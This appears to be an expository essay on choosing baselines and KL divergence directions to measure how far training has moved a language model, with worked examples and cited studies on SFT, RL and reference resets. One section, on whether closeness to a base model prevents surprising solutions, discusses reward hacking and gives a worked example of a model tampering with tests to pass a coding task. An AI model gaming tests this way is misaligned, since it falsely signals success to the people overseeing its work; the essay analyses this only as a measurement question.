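# Choosing a baseline and a divergence when measuring how far training has moved a language model

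## What training pressure means and how a divergence measures it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and training changes those probabilities. Training pressure is how strongly training has pushed a model away from a reference distribution, a set of probabilities that counts as the starting point or the normal case. A developer may want to measure it to stop a training run before the model drifts into odd behaviour, or to compare two methods that reach the same score. Researchers usually measure it with a divergence, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions agree and positive when they differ. The most common one in this field is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL.

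### How training changes a model's probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It then draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. The model therefore defines a distribution over all possible responses to any prompt, and a model viewed this way is called a policy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a comparison of two models over a response splits into one term per token.

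Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and each update raises the probability of the token that came next. The resulting pretrained base model continues text in the style of its corpus, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of objective on example responses, which raises the probability of those responses.

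In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the update raises the probability of responses that scored well for their prompt and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) identifies two differences between the SFT and RL objectives. SFT uses text from fixed outside annotations while RL samples from the model's current distribution, and only RL directly lowers the probability of poor outputs. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or from a simple rule, such as the one in *DAPO* (2025), which gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

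When the reward comes from human feedback, the training objective often already includes a divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the policy maximizes its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy, often the SFT model. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Without that penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. The divergence that people quote as training pressure is therefore frequently one that the objective already penalized during training.

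### KL divergence and its two directions

Take two distributions, P and Q, over the same responses. For a response y, the log-ratio is log(P(y) / Q(y)), which is positive where P gives y more probability than Q does and negative where P gives it less. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from P:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

KL is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

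The average runs over samples from the first distribution, so the order matters. Suppose a reference model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and after training the model gives each answer half the time. With the trained model first, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. With the reference first, it is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. This asymmetry is one reason KL is not a true distance, though Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners call it one for convenience.

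Reverse KL means KL(trained || reference), an average over text that the trained policy generates. Forward KL means KL(reference || trained), an average over text from the reference. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) uses the names the same way, for the order of the arguments when one distribution stays fixed and training adjusts the other.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the average from samples. Lambert describes the usual method for reverse KL. The trained model generates a response, and both models compute the log-probability of each token. Researchers add up the log-probabilities for each model, then subtract the reference model's total from the trained model's. The mean difference over many responses approximates the divergence. The difference for a single response can be negative, even though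 the true average cannot. Estimating forward KL requires responses generated by the reference model instead.

The choice of prompts also affects the published figure, because each prompt has its own pair of distributions and the figure is an average over prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues average over prompts from the new task that the model is learning. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines its measure over a general set of inputs, which need not resemble the training task. Two studies could therefore report different figures for the same pair of models, even if they measure the divergence in the same direction.

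Rounding errors can also make very small readings unreliable. When two distributions are nearly equal, the positive and negative terms in the sum almost cancel, and Amos shows that rounding errors in standard code can then overwhelm what is left. Lower-precision number formats make this worse. The problem matters mostly at the start of training, when the policy is still close to its reference. Amos studies only the arithmetic and does not measure how the errors affect a full training run.

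### Names that differ between papers

The terms "forward" and "reverse" are unreliable without the formula. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025), a paper on image generation, swaps them, using "reverse KL" when the fixed target distribution comes first and "forward KL" when the model comes first. Yuan and colleagues avoid both names and write "anchored KL" for KL(reference || trained). Word order in prose can also mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues write of the divergence "between the fine-tuned and base policy", but their formula puts the starting policy first, which makes it a forward KL.

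A deeper confusion arises because some papers do not measure from a starting model at all. They measure from an ideal target, the policy that training would reach if it succeeded completely. For RL with a KL penalty, that target has an exact form:

target(y) = reference(y) · exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the target as the reference with its probabilities tilted toward high-reward responses. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(trained || target), since the two quantities differ only by a constant and a factor of β. People therefore correctly say that RL "minimizes reverse KL", but the second distribution in that KL is the target, not the reference.

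In the yes-or-no example, if "no" earns a reward of 1 and "yes" earns 0, with β at about 0.455, the target is an even split between the answers. At the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference, KL(trained || target) is 0.37 nats and KL(trained || reference) is zero. At the end, KL(trained || target) is zero and KL(trained || reference) is 0.51 nats. Both are reverse KLs with the trained policy first, but KL(trained || target) falls over the run while KL(trained || reference) rises, and only the latter measures how far training has moved the model.

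The same mistake is easy to make with SFT. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard result that the SFT objective is equivalent to minimizing forward KL from the demonstrations, KL(demonstrations || trained). The demonstrations may be far from anything the base model would write, so SFT can still move the model far from where it began. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) combines both kinds of term in one objective, a forward KL from the data to the policy plus β times a reverse KL from the policy to its reference. Lambert also uses KL in both ways within one chapter.

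### Divergence as selection

A number of nats means little by itself. One way to read it is as the severity of a filter. Suppose someone takes a reference distribution and keeps only the responses that belong to some set, discarding the rest. If the reference gave that set a total probability of p, every surviving response becomes 1/p times as likely as before. The log-ratio is then log(1/p) for every response that the filtered distribution can produce, and so the average, KL(filtered || reference), is log(1/p) as well. Keeping the best 1 in 32 responses costs log₂ 32, which is 5 bits, or about 3.5 nats. (Best-of-n, in which a developer draws n responses and keeps the top-scoring one, costs a little less at n = 32, because the winner of a random batch is not always among the best thirty-second.)

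Filtering the reference also gives the smallest reverse KL of any policy confined to that set. Any other distribution confined to the set has a reverse KL of log(1/p) plus its own divergence from the filtered reference. A policy that only partly favours the set has a smaller reverse KL. If training leads a model to give a response from the top 1/32 half of the time, and otherwise leaves the relative odds alone, the reverse KL is about 1.5 bits. The log(1/p) result holds only with the trained distribution first. In the other order, the divergence is infinite because the reference assigns probability to discarded responses that the filtered distribution can never produce.

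The idea of measuring optimization by how improbable its result is predates its use on language models. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all possible outcomes by an agent's preferences, finding the share at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and taking the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure with an explicit default distribution. In its example, an agent that achieves the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has exerted 2 bits of optimization, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good.

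If a policy is the reference filtered to its best responses, its KL from the reference equals the filter threshold's value in bits on Yudkowsky's scale. In general the two measures differ, because Yudkowsky's needs a preference ordering and KL does not. For example, if training reduces a model to repeating one response of middling quality, to which the reference gave a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰, its reverse KL is 100 bits. Its optimization power is only 1 bit, because half of the responses sampled from the reference would be at least as good. A large KL is therefore not evidence that a model has become better at anything.

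### The dispute over the default distribution

Both measures need a description of what would happen without optimization. Yudkowsky stated that the improbability is relative to a prior measure over unoptimized outcomes, and much of the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concerns where such a prior could come from. Garrett Baker objected that, on this approach, learning more about an agent's inner workings seems to make its outputs less optimized, because nothing the agent does surprises an observer who understands it completely. One reply was that the measure is meant to capture how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were present, so knowledge of the optimizer does not change the result. Another reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, the robot has exerted 11 bits of optimization,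 however well its builder understands it.

A later objection in the same thread goes further and holds that finding the default distribution is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible measure should credit the person who gets one in the desert with more optimization. A suitable default distribution would do that, but constructing it requires already knowing which outcomes are hard to reach in which surroundings, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. Defenders of the measure replied that one can replace imagined alternatives with a controlled experiment in which the messy room is set up twice, once with the robot and once without. One of them argued that the choice of a default is unavoidable, and that any measure presented as having no prior will turn out to contain one.

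The objection is weaker for language models because an observer doesn't have to imagine the default. The developer normally still has the earlier model, can run it on the same prompts, and can easily compute a divergence from it. But a language model has several earlier versions, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to treat as the untouched case. The objector was right that the choice of default determines much of the result. Suppose a fully trained model always opens its answer with the same polite sentence, which the pretrained base model would write once in a million tries and the SFT model once in four. The opening alone contributes about 20 bits of reverse KL from the base model and 2 bits from the SFT model.

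### Pressure applied and displacement achieved

A divergence measures how far a language model's distribution ended up from the reference. It compares only the two distributions and ignores the route between them, so it doesn't measure pressure in the sense of the force applied during training, such as the size of the reward, the number of update steps and the amount of feedback. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* drew a similar distinction between power, which an observer can see in its effects on the world, and effort or "pressure", which depends on the particular search process and how much work it did.

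The amount of training doesn't determine how far a model moves. Suppose an RL method scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and the model already answers every prompt correctly every time. All the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, so the reward produces no update, however many steps the developer runs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold KL(trained || reference) near a target value. Two runs controlled this way can finish at the same KL even if one received far more feedback.

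Conversely, equal results can come with unequal displacement. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with SFT in some runs and RL in others. The two methods reached similar performance on the new task, but RL did so with much smaller shifts in KL(starting model || trained), even though its objective contained no KL penalty. Their explanation is that many different distributions solve the same task. RL reweights responses that the model already produces with some frequency, and so tends to settle on a nearby solution, while SFT heads for whatever distribution the labels came from. (Their "base" model had already been through instruction tuning, so it is not a pretrained base model in the usual sense.)

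A model can also move further from its reference without improving. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 300,000 questions paired with bare final answers. KL(reference || trained) rose throughout the run, while average reasoning performance fell at first and never rose much above its starting level. When they updated only selected layers on the same kind of data, several configurations improved the target task and preserved reasoning. They conclude that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Their analysis also shows that for small updates the divergence grows with the square of the parameter change, so moving twice as far in a given direction gives about four times the KL. A large displacement can also be acceptable. *DAPO* drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its initial distribution and doesn't need the restriction.

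Calling a divergence "training pressure" therefore means inferring that training pushed the model from the fact that the model moved. The inference is often reasonable, but the measured size of the movement depends on the choice of baseline and divergence. The baseline is the distribution that counts as zero pressure, which could be the pretrained base model, the SFT model, or the behaviour of actual people. If the divergence is KL, the choice also includes which distribution comes first.

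## Measuring from the pretrained base model

The pretrained base model is a strong candidate for the zero point because every later version of a language model descends from it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model built from one base model: Think models, which reason at length before answering; Instruct models, which answer directly; and RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model into reinforcement learning. The Instruct models' supervised fine-tuning (SFT) began from the Think models' SFT checkpoint. If researchers measured each final model from the start of its last training stage, the figures would have different zero points, whereas KL(trained || base) measures them all from the same one.

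A fixed baseline also helps within a single run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model. The objective penalized KL(trained || reference), but the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalized divergence returned to zero about 25 times over 10,400 steps. Measuring the total movement would require comparing the trained model with the original base model.

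Measuring from the base model also counts supervised fine-tuning as pressure. With the SFT model as the baseline, everything that SFT taught, such as a house style or a habit of refusing certain requests, registers as zero. That can leave out a lot. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared Mistral-7B-v0.2, a base model, with fine-tuned versions of itself at each token of 25 fixed responses from a dataset. Fine-tuning on only three examples produced a gap in next-token KL that lasted through the response, and fine-tuning on 4,000 examples produced a larger one. (The text came from neither model, so these figures are neither forward nor reverse KL.)

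The base model is also a practical baseline because anyone with its weights can compute the exact probability it gives to any response, which nobody can do for a human writer. But some developers keep the weights private. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

The last argument for the base model is that pretraining doesn't reward outcomes, so the model's habits should reflect its corpus and not a scorer's preferences. KL(trained || base) then measures how severely someone would have to filter the base model's imitations of that corpus to get the trained policy's output. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures the diversity of a set of responses by how surprising each one is given the others. It uses a base model to calculate surprise for a similar reason, since human-feedback training has already shaped the probabilities of an instruction-tuned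 model.

### Whether closeness to the base model prevents surprising solutions

If a base model is a safe imitator, staying close to it might keep a trained model safe. The forum post *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model in modern RL?* explores this idea, starting with a thought experiment about a device that brings about a stated outcome by any available route. Asked to get an elderly mother out of a burning building, the device blows up the building and throws her clear. The post's author thinks such failures were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models, and asks why.

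The proposed answer comes from a review of training methods from 1992 to 2024, a period in which researchers increasingly limited how far an update could change the probabilities of a policy's actions. Suppose training has taught a model that carrying the mother out through the front door is good and leaving her inside is bad. A method that makes small changes will shift probability between those two actions. It won't produce an explosion unless the model has already tried something similar and succeeded. The author adds that developers would prefer to limit changes in outcomes rather than actions, and that bad surprises become less likely but remain possible.

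The post conflates staying close to the previous policy with staying close to a fixed reference. Trust region policy optimization (2015) and proximal policy optimization (2017) limit each update relative to the policy just before it, but many small updates can still add up to a large distance. Only a penalty against a fixed reference limits the total distance, and R1-Zero's reference was not fixed.

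A commenter replying to the post doubts that a KL penalty affects a model's plans. In their view, the penalty works at the level of sentences, where it prevents gibberish and keeps the text natural. A model can still write long, fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking, meaning a high score earned by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

A KL penalty measured from the base model could allow a harmful plan while preventing a harmless change of style. Suppose a base model asked to fix a program decides to tamper with the tests once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes it always tamper, but leaves the relative probabilities of the tampering responses unchanged, KL(trained || base) is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A harmless change of style that adds an average of 0.05 nats per token adds 25 nats over a 500-token response.

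*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) offers some evidence in the same direction. It found the tokens where two models disagreed most, measured by the KL at each position divided by the sum of the two distributions' entropies, and then sampled short continuations from both models. The differences were mostly in form, such as LaTeX formatting or a Markdown heading in place of bold text. However, short continuations are a poor test of long plans, and because the method ranks single tokens, it could miss a difference that builds up gradually over many tokens.

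The disagreement depends on how improbable the bad plan is under the base model. Making a plan certain when its base probability is one in 10³⁰ requires a KL of 69 nats, so a modest KL does rule that out. But people tamper with tests and write about it, so the base probability of test tampering may be far higher. Sampling also limits which plans the reward can reinforce, with or without a penalty. R1-Zero's training drew 512 responses per step, about 5.3 million in all. In that many draws from an unchanging policy, a one-in-a-million plan would appear about five times, while a plan at one in 10³⁰ would almost certainly never appear.

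### Chat formats the base model has never seen

Developers usually format conversations for a trained model with a chat template, which marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens. A base model may never have been trained on those tokens. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models whose chat tokens had random embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network) throughout pretraining. The developers first trained those embeddings in mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data after the main pretraining run. In the larger model, the mismatch with ordinary tokens destabilized training.

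Unfamiliar markers distort the measurement in two ways. In the prompt, they are noise to the base model and can change its predictions for the whole response. In the response, the trained policy ends its turn with a marker that the base model almost never produces, because pretraining only lowers the probability of a token that never appears in the data. If the trained policy gives the end marker a probability near 1 and the base model gives it one in a million, that token adds 13.8 nats to KL(trained || base). This is twice the contribution of the test-tampering plan, but it reflects only that the model learned to end its turn.

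The size of the distortion depends on the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that many models ship with untrained special tokens, but also that some tokens expected to be untrained had evidently appeared in the training text, probably because code and tutorials mention them. Ettinger and colleagues tested adding chat tokens to the mid-training data. The models kept emitting the tokens in their answers, which broke the automatic grading, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The same layout written in ordinary text scored 46.02. They left the template and its special tokens out of the final mix, so anyone who compares an Olmo 3 chat model with Olmo 3 Base in chat format will run into this distortion.

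Even without strange tokens, a base model's behaviour depends heavily on the layout of the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave two Qwen2.5-Math base models the same questions in four formats. Their average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Prompt format | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
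| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

A base model that scores 38.2 with one prompt and 0.0 with another is plainly producing different distributions from the same weights, even though accuracy does not measure the divergence between them. The definition of a baseline therefore needs to include the prompt as well as the model.

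One remedy is to exclude the special tokens from the calculation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) does this to compare a single model's predictions for the same text under different role labels, using KL(assistant || user) among other comparisons. At each position, it removes the control tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one before computing the KL. Applied to a trained model and its base, the same step would remove the end marker's contribution to the KL, but not the effect of unfamiliar tokens in the prompt.

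Dropping the template for both models solves that problem but changes what the researcher measures. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With chat templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the metaphors were more varied and included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. A trained model without its template is not the policy that users interact with. It is better to give each model the question in a format it can handle, plain text for the base model and the template for the trained one, and compare only the probabilities of the response text.

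A researcher can go further and give the base model a few-shot prompt, a handful of example questions and answers placed before the real question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that base models behave much like their aligned versions when given a suitable prefix. In the Mistral experiment, adding such a prompt substantially changed the base model's next-token distribution only for the first few tokens of the response. After that, the KL from the unprompted base model fell to about zero. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) likewise found that predictions with and without examples differed at the early tokens of the query and at separators, but largely agreed on later response tokens.

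We would expect this if the examples mainly establish what kind of document the base model is continuing. Once an answer has begun, its own text provides that information. A few-shot baseline therefore removes much of the divergence that comes from learning to answer at all, and keeps the divergence that comes from lasting changes in how the model writes. It also makes the examples part of the baseline, and they can hurt performance. In the table, the 7-billion-parameter model scored much lower with four worked examples than with the question alone.

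### What base models already contain

Base models in recent families have often learned to do more than continue ordinary text, contrary to what the argument from imitation assumes. Ettinger and colleagues publish the full recipe for Olmo 3 Base, including a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens. About 6% of that mix is instruction data and about 8% is "thinking traces", worked reasoning that other models generated. Synthetic text of all kinds makes up more than half. In a test on an earlier version of the mix, the instruction data and thinking traces raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7, and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

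Olmo 3 Base was trained by imitation, but some of the text it imitated came from models trained with reinforcement learning. The thinking traces in its training data include output from QwQ, Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini. Olmo 3 Base can learn habits that a reward instilled in those models through ordinary next-token prediction, and a divergence measured from Olmo 3 Base does not capture that earlier effect of reward.

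Deliberately leaving out synthetic data does not fully solve this. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the training corpus for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model beneath R1-Zero, consisted of plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. But some of the crawled pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Any base model trained on a recent crawl has probably also seen some model-written text.

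Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they call it "a nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make these models "SFT-like" before any fine-tuning. They infer this from the models' behaviour because Qwen's data is not public, but *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also notes that the Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions well.

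The zero point therefore differs between model families. If a base model answers a question directly one time in ten, training it to always answer adds at least ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL. If the base model already always answers, the same behaviour adds nothing. Two companies could run identical fine-tuning and report different pressure because one had already trained some of the behaviour during mid-training. KL(trained || base) is still a fair way to compare models that share a base, but comparisons between families are doubtful. Researchers can partly avoid this problem with Olmo 3, because its developers released the intermediate checkpoints, so a checkpoint from before mid-training can serve as the baseline.

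### Reinforcement learning that starts from the base model

R1-Zero made it popular to skip supervised fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags around the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists similar runs, including Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained from MiMo-7B-Base.

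These runs start from the base model, so KL(trained || base) and KL(trained || starting policy) are the same number, and it includes no change from an earlier SFT stage. One reason *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) gives for this design is that results of reinforcement learning on fine-tuned models vary so much that it is hard to isolate what the reinforcement learning contributed.

The problems of format and contamination remain. Part of R1-Zero's displacement must come from learning to write the tags. With the DeepSeek-R1 template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 0.0 before training, and some of its movement will restore abilities that the template disrupted. Ettinger and colleagues chose simple prompts for their RL-Zero models because these greatly outperformed standard chat templates. Most copies of R1-Zero start from Qwen2.5, according to Liu and colleagues, and these models may already have had something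 like SFT. *SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models in this way and found distinct patterns of behaviour during training. Responses grew notably longer in all of them except Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Many of these runs have no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty guards against errors in a reward model, whose scores become unreliable on text far from its training data. A rule that checks a final answer works equally well on any text, so it doesn't need this protection, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation needed to run a reference model. Ettinger and colleagues also removed the penalty and report that this caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training.

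The divergence is easier to interpret in a run without the penalty, since nothing in the objective holds it down. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows such a run, starting from the OLMo-2-7B base model. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while KL(trained || base) rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape and says that a very large KL usually points to a bug or a broken model.

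By 2026 the penalty was disappearing from recipes for models that use tools, whatever checkpoint they started from. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy. When his own team trained agents to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Developers now put more effort into keeping the policy close to the copy of the model that generated its latest training responses. This continues the trend towards small updates that the forum post described, but it no longer ties the policy to a known-good base model.

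## Measuring from the supervised fine-tuned model

Measuring from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model isolates the change due to reward optimization. KL(trained || SFT) is zero when reinforcement learning begins, so any later divergence comes from that stage. KL(trained || base) combines the effects of the reward and the demonstrations. The SFT model also shares the trained policy's chat template and end-of-turn marker, so this comparison avoids the distortions that unfamiliar tokens cause in a base model.

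Another reason to measure from the SFT model is that a learned reward is most reliable on text like the SFT model's. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually sample pairs of responses from the initial model, ask people which is better, and train the reward model on the answers. KL(trained || SFT) therefore tracks how far the policy has moved from the kind of text in the reward model's training data, which is why researchers often plot true quality against distance from a fine-tuned starting model.

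The SFT model is also the anchor that most preference-training methods already use. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, call a reverse-KL penalty towards it the de facto standard, and give InstructGPT and Claude as examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, uses the same anchor less visibly. For each pair, a model's margin is the log-probability it gives the preferred response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is

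−log σ(β · (margin of trained policy − margin of reference))

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained policy's margin grows relative to the reference's, so DPO measures progress from the SFT model even though its loss has no explicit KL term.

### What the SFT baseline hides

Measuring from the SFT model leaves out whatever SFT taught, which can be much of what a model has learned about a task. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. The model solved 50.8% of the GSM8K problems after 100 steps of SFT and 77.5% after three epochs (passes through the data). Preference training raised that to 83.9%. With the SFT model as the baseline, only the training that produced the last 6.4 points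 would count as pressure.

The boundary between SFT and reward optimization is also blurred. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples many responses, keeps those that score well on a reward, and runs ordinary SFT on them. Xiong and colleagues note that their own SFT stage can be seen as an instance of this method. KL(trained || SFT) includes the effect of this fine-tuning only if the developer does it after saving the SFT checkpoint.

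"The SFT model" can also refer to more than one distribution. Xiong and colleagues started preference training from checkpoints after one, two and three epochs of SFT, which scored 75.1%, 75.3% and 77.5% on GSM8K. Preference training added 5.5, 7.1 and 6.4 points respectively. Any of the three checkpoints could serve as the SFT baseline, and all of them were trained from a model that Google had already instruction-tuned.

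Measuring progress from the SFT model can also hide that model's errors. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this weakens DPO. Suppose the reference has a margin of −3 on some pair, meaning that it strongly favours the rejected response, and the trained policy has reached −1. The policy still gives the rejected response about 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. But because its margin is 2 higher than the reference's, DPO's weight on the pair has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 (with β at 1).

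Using a better reference only partly solves the problem of the reference favouring the rejected response. One study compared three versions of Llama-3-8B as references on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset: the base model, an SFT model and a preference-trained model. The stronger references favoured the rejected response less often, but even the preference-trained one did so on about 45% of pairs. The study's remedy, treating the reference as neutral on those pairs, improved on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms across the main tests.

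### Converting between the two baselines

A simple identity connects the two baselines. Write p for the trained policy, s for the SFT model and b for the base model. For any response, log(p/b) = log(p/s) + log(s/b). Averaging both sides over responses drawn from p gives

KL(p || b) = KL(p || s) + E_p[log(s/b)]

where E_p means the average over text from the trained policy. The last term is the part that the SFT baseline leaves out. It measures how much more probable SFT made the text that the trained policy now writes.

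Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with these probabilities:

| Response | Base model b | SFT model s | Trained policy p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Response C contributes nothing, because all three models agree on it. The other two give:

- KL(p || s) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.120 nats
- E_p[log(s/b)] = 0.1 · ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.8 · ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.485 nats
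- KL(p || b) = 0.120 + 0.485 = 0.605 nats

Measuring each stage separately and adding the results gives the wrong total. The SFT stage has KL(s || b) = 0.208 nats, and 0.208 + 0.120 is 0.328, little more than half of 0.605. The sum falls short because KL(s || b) averages over the SFT model's text, while the identity averages over the trained policy's. SFT doubled the probability of B, and reinforcement learning then made B more common still, so the change from SFT gets more weight in the trained policy's average. The stages add up exactly only when log(s/b) has the same average under both models.

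Now suppose that reinforcement learning had undone the SFT and returned the policy to b. Its divergence from the SFT model would be 0.208 nats, compared with 0.120 for p, but its divergence from the base model would be zero. The two baselines therefore rank this policy and p in opposite orders. Both measurements are correct, because reinforcement learning would have changed the SFT model in a way that restored the base model's behaviour.

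A researcher can compute both numbers by scoring one set of the trained policy's responses under all three models. The difference between the two averages is the SFT term, and any distortion from the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat format is confined to that term. Reporting both numbers takes one extra scoring pass, and readers learn much more from the two together than from either alone.

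### References that move

If the SFT model stays the reference throughout training, the logged KL measures the model's net movement since SFT. When developers reset the reference during training, as R1-Zero's did, the logged KL measures only the net movement since the last reset, while the total drift from the SFT model can keep growing.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the exact result. If every round fully optimizes the penalized reward and the reference then resets, the policy after t rounds is

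start(y) · exp(t · reward(y) / β) / Z

where start is the model before the first round. This is the target distribution for RL with a KL penalty, with the reward multiplied by t. Ackermann and colleagues state the equivalent result in terms of the penalty: i rounds with resets have the same optimum as a single run with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i.

For example, suppose the SFT model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the best policy answers correctly 2.7% of the time, and further training doesn't change that. If the reference is reset after every round, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, and after ten rounds the policy is correct 99.6% of the time. No round moves the policy by more than 0.13 nats, and the ten steps sum to about 0.5 nats, but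 KL(trained || SFT) is about 4.6 nats. Logging only the distance from the latest reference would miss most of this movement.

Developers reset the reference because a fixed one can stall training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank, so its developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot. *ARMOR* (2026) found that resetting every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting. The quality of the new reference also mattered. Training improved performance even when it began from a checkpoint that had already declined, but final performance was higher when it began from the best checkpoint.

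Huang and colleagues explain this theoretically with a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, but standard policy-gradient training drives that response's probability close to zero while the average reward rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy pulls the policy back only after the probability has collapsed. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round. If each round comes close enough to its target, then on most prompts the policy keeps giving the best responses at least half as often as the starting model did. The collapse example is a worst case with a single prompt, and the full convergence proofs cover simplified models, so the theory doesn't show how often language models fail this way.

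The experimental results favour resets in most of these comparisons, but not all:

| Source and task | Model | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, GSM8K accuracy | Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 79.9% | 83.9% |
| Xiong and colleagues, MATH accuracy | Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 48.0% | 51.2% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summarization win rate | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summarization win rate | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
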